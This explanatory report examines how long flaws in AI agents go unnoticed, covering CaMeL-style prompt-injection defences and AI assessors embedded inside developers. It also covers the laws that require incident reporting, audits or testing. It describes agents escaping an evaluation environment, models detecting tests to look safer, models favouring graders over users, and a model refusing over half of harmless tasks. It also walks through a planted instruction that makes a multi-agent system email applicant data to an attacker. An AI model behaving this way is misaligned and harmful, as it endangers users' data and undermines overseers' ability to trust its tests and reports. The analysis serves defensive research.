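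When an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, its planner has to prepare for many possible screens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that the models wrote about 35 times as much text with CaMeL as without it.

The loss may shrink as models improve. It was 13.4 points instead of 21.6 for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Other designs may also lose less. ROPE, which also tracks where data comes from, lost at most 7 points in *AutoDojo*, but it let through 11.4% of attacks on workplace chat with GPT-4o-mini, while CaMeL let through none. Several of the *AutoDojo* researchers also built ROPE.

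#### Gaps between safe parts

Companies increasingly use one agent to direct several others, and CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues with three agents, all using CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the text as untrusted. But the agent in charge put the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated that request as a trusted instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

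The researchers proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy with a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property. They then built a version that passes instructions and data between agents separately. It stopped all 949 attacks on each of the five models and lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

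A proof about a design does not cover mistakes in the software that implements it. The paper cites Garby and colleagues, who found that CaMeL's tracking can miss connections, so a value can keep its trusted label even though untrusted data influenced it. The new version has the same flaw.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a worse result for agents that work through a command line, where its adaptation of a CaMeL-style control gave no measurable protection. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. A command line may be an especially bad case because a single tool there can do almost anything.

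A fixed plan alone would not have stopped EchoLeak either, because the data left through an image in Copilot's answer, which needed no tool call. A designer would also have had to recognise the displayed answer as an exfiltration channel and write a policy for it. Designs like CaMeL can remove a class of attack, but only from the routes their designers have listed, so someone still has to search for the routes they missed.

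### Where the comparison with software flaws breaks down

A model's dispositions are its tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. Unlike an image filter's behavior, they may differ between a test and real use, and a programmer may not be able to repair them in one place.

Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. A disposition is harder to remove than a flaw in code because there is no faulty line to delete. The developer can train the model further and test it again, but the tendency may survive in situations the tests don't include. Training can also strengthen a tendency. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what would satisfy their graders over what users asked for during training.

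A model may also detect a test and behave differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports increased signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Peters-Gill and colleagues may have seen the same effect. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their benchmark, and they suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. The refusals made the model look less useful than it is, but detecting a test could also lead another model to behave in ways that make it look safer than it is.

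This weakens the statistical evidence from tests that find no failures. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03%. But if the model recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved more safely in those, only 1,000 tests were informative, and the limit rises to 0.3%. The vendor can't make this correction without knowing what share of the tests the model recognised. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, makes tests harder to recognise.

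Harm can also occur before a flaw is discovered, and even before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A capable agent can already do damage when it is first used internally, so the latent period should start then.

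#### Five versions with one flaw

Suppose version 1 of an agent has a flaw that takes ten months to find, about as long as the one in GitLab Duo Chat took. The vendor releases a new version every three months and builds each one from the previous one.

| Month | Event | Versions released with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Version 1 released | 1 |
| 3 | Version 2 released | 2 |
| 6 | Version 3 released | 3 |
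| 9 | Version 4 released | 4 |
| 10 | Someone finds the flaw | 4 |
| 12 | Version 5 released | 5 |
| 13 | Vendor fixes the flaw | 5 |

Three successors ship before anyone knows about the flaw, and a fourth ships while the vendor is repairing it. In general, the number that ship before discovery is the latent period divided by the time between versions, rounded down. That number would be one for the median latent period in the dated cases, 159 days, and six for the longest, 591 days.

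Versions 2 to 4 may pass the same tests as version 1, but if those tests can't detect the flaw, the later passes add no evidence that it is absent. The vendor could easily mistake these passes for a growing record of safety.

If an attacker has a 1% chance each month of using the flaw to cause serious harm, the chance over ten months is 9.6%. Finding the flaw within a month would reduce it to 1%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be, so the answer differs for a stolen mailbox and a disabled hospital.

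This example assumes that each version inherits the flaw. A new version might remove it by accident, for instance if the vendor replaced the affected feature. A model's disposition could persist longer than such a flaw if the vendor trains each model much like the last.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers have examined OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting assessors work inside their companies, where they can see models during training and internal use.

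Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

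METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of its first reports from this kind of access, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from AI that automates research. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed, and a vendor that releases every three months would have shipped another version by then.

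In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions had affected the evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ.

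| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls, and check whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception |

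METR's task is the most relevant to how long flaws go unnoticed, because it compares what the vendor found with what an outsider finds in the same material.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

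Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions under which one team works. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' full reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

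Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months. According to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Secrecy of this kind stops outsiders from calculating the latent period and from checking other products for the same problem, but it doesn't lengthen the period, which ends when the assessors find the flaw. A short visit is a more direct limit, because a team that leaves after six weeks can't find a flaw introduced by a new version in the seventh. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* instead assessed whole companies, and METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of release dates.

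None of the tasks OpenAI announced is to search finished products for exfiltration channels. The assessors may find dangerous dispositions sooner, but finding a flaw like EchoLeak could still be left to bounty hunters and security firms.

### What the laws require

Four recent laws require developers to report incidents, submit to audits or test their products, but only some of these duties could help anyone find a flaw sooner.

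| Law | Main duties | Likely effect on latent periods |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Mostly records, though whistleblowers may speak sooner |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Records |
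| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Could shorten them if auditors test the systems |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, in stages from September 2026 | Report exploited flaws within 24 hours and, from December 2027, test products regularly and accept outside reports | Testing and outside reports could shorten them |

A reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, usually after someone has already found the flaw. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours therefore means the authorities learn of the incident sooner, but it doesn't speed up discovery of the flaw. Faster reports could help other vendors check for the same class of attack if the authorities pass on enough detail.

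The American state laws also apply only to developers of the most powerful models, and they concern extreme harm. California's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The theft of someone's emails through Copilot would not qualify, so these laws will add little to the record of ordinary flaws in AI features.

Illinois's audits could do more, depending on what the auditors check. An auditor who reads the company's safety framework and confirms that staff followed it probably won't find new flaws. One who attacks the product, or compares outside reports with the company's internal records, could find flaws and measure how many the company missed. But the audits are annual, so if a company releases a new version every three months, a flaw introduced just after one audit could be in four versions by the next.

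The European law fits the flaws in the dated cases most closely because it covers software products in general. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must test their products' security regularly, have a policy for coordinated disclosure and give outsiders an address for reporting flaws. This should matter for AI products because many of their vendors had no way to receive such reports when Piao and colleagues checked. However, the law mostly leaves out standalone cloud services, and many assistants run entirely on the vendor's servers. Other European security rules may cover the vendors of those assistants, but this law would not require them to test their products or accept reports.
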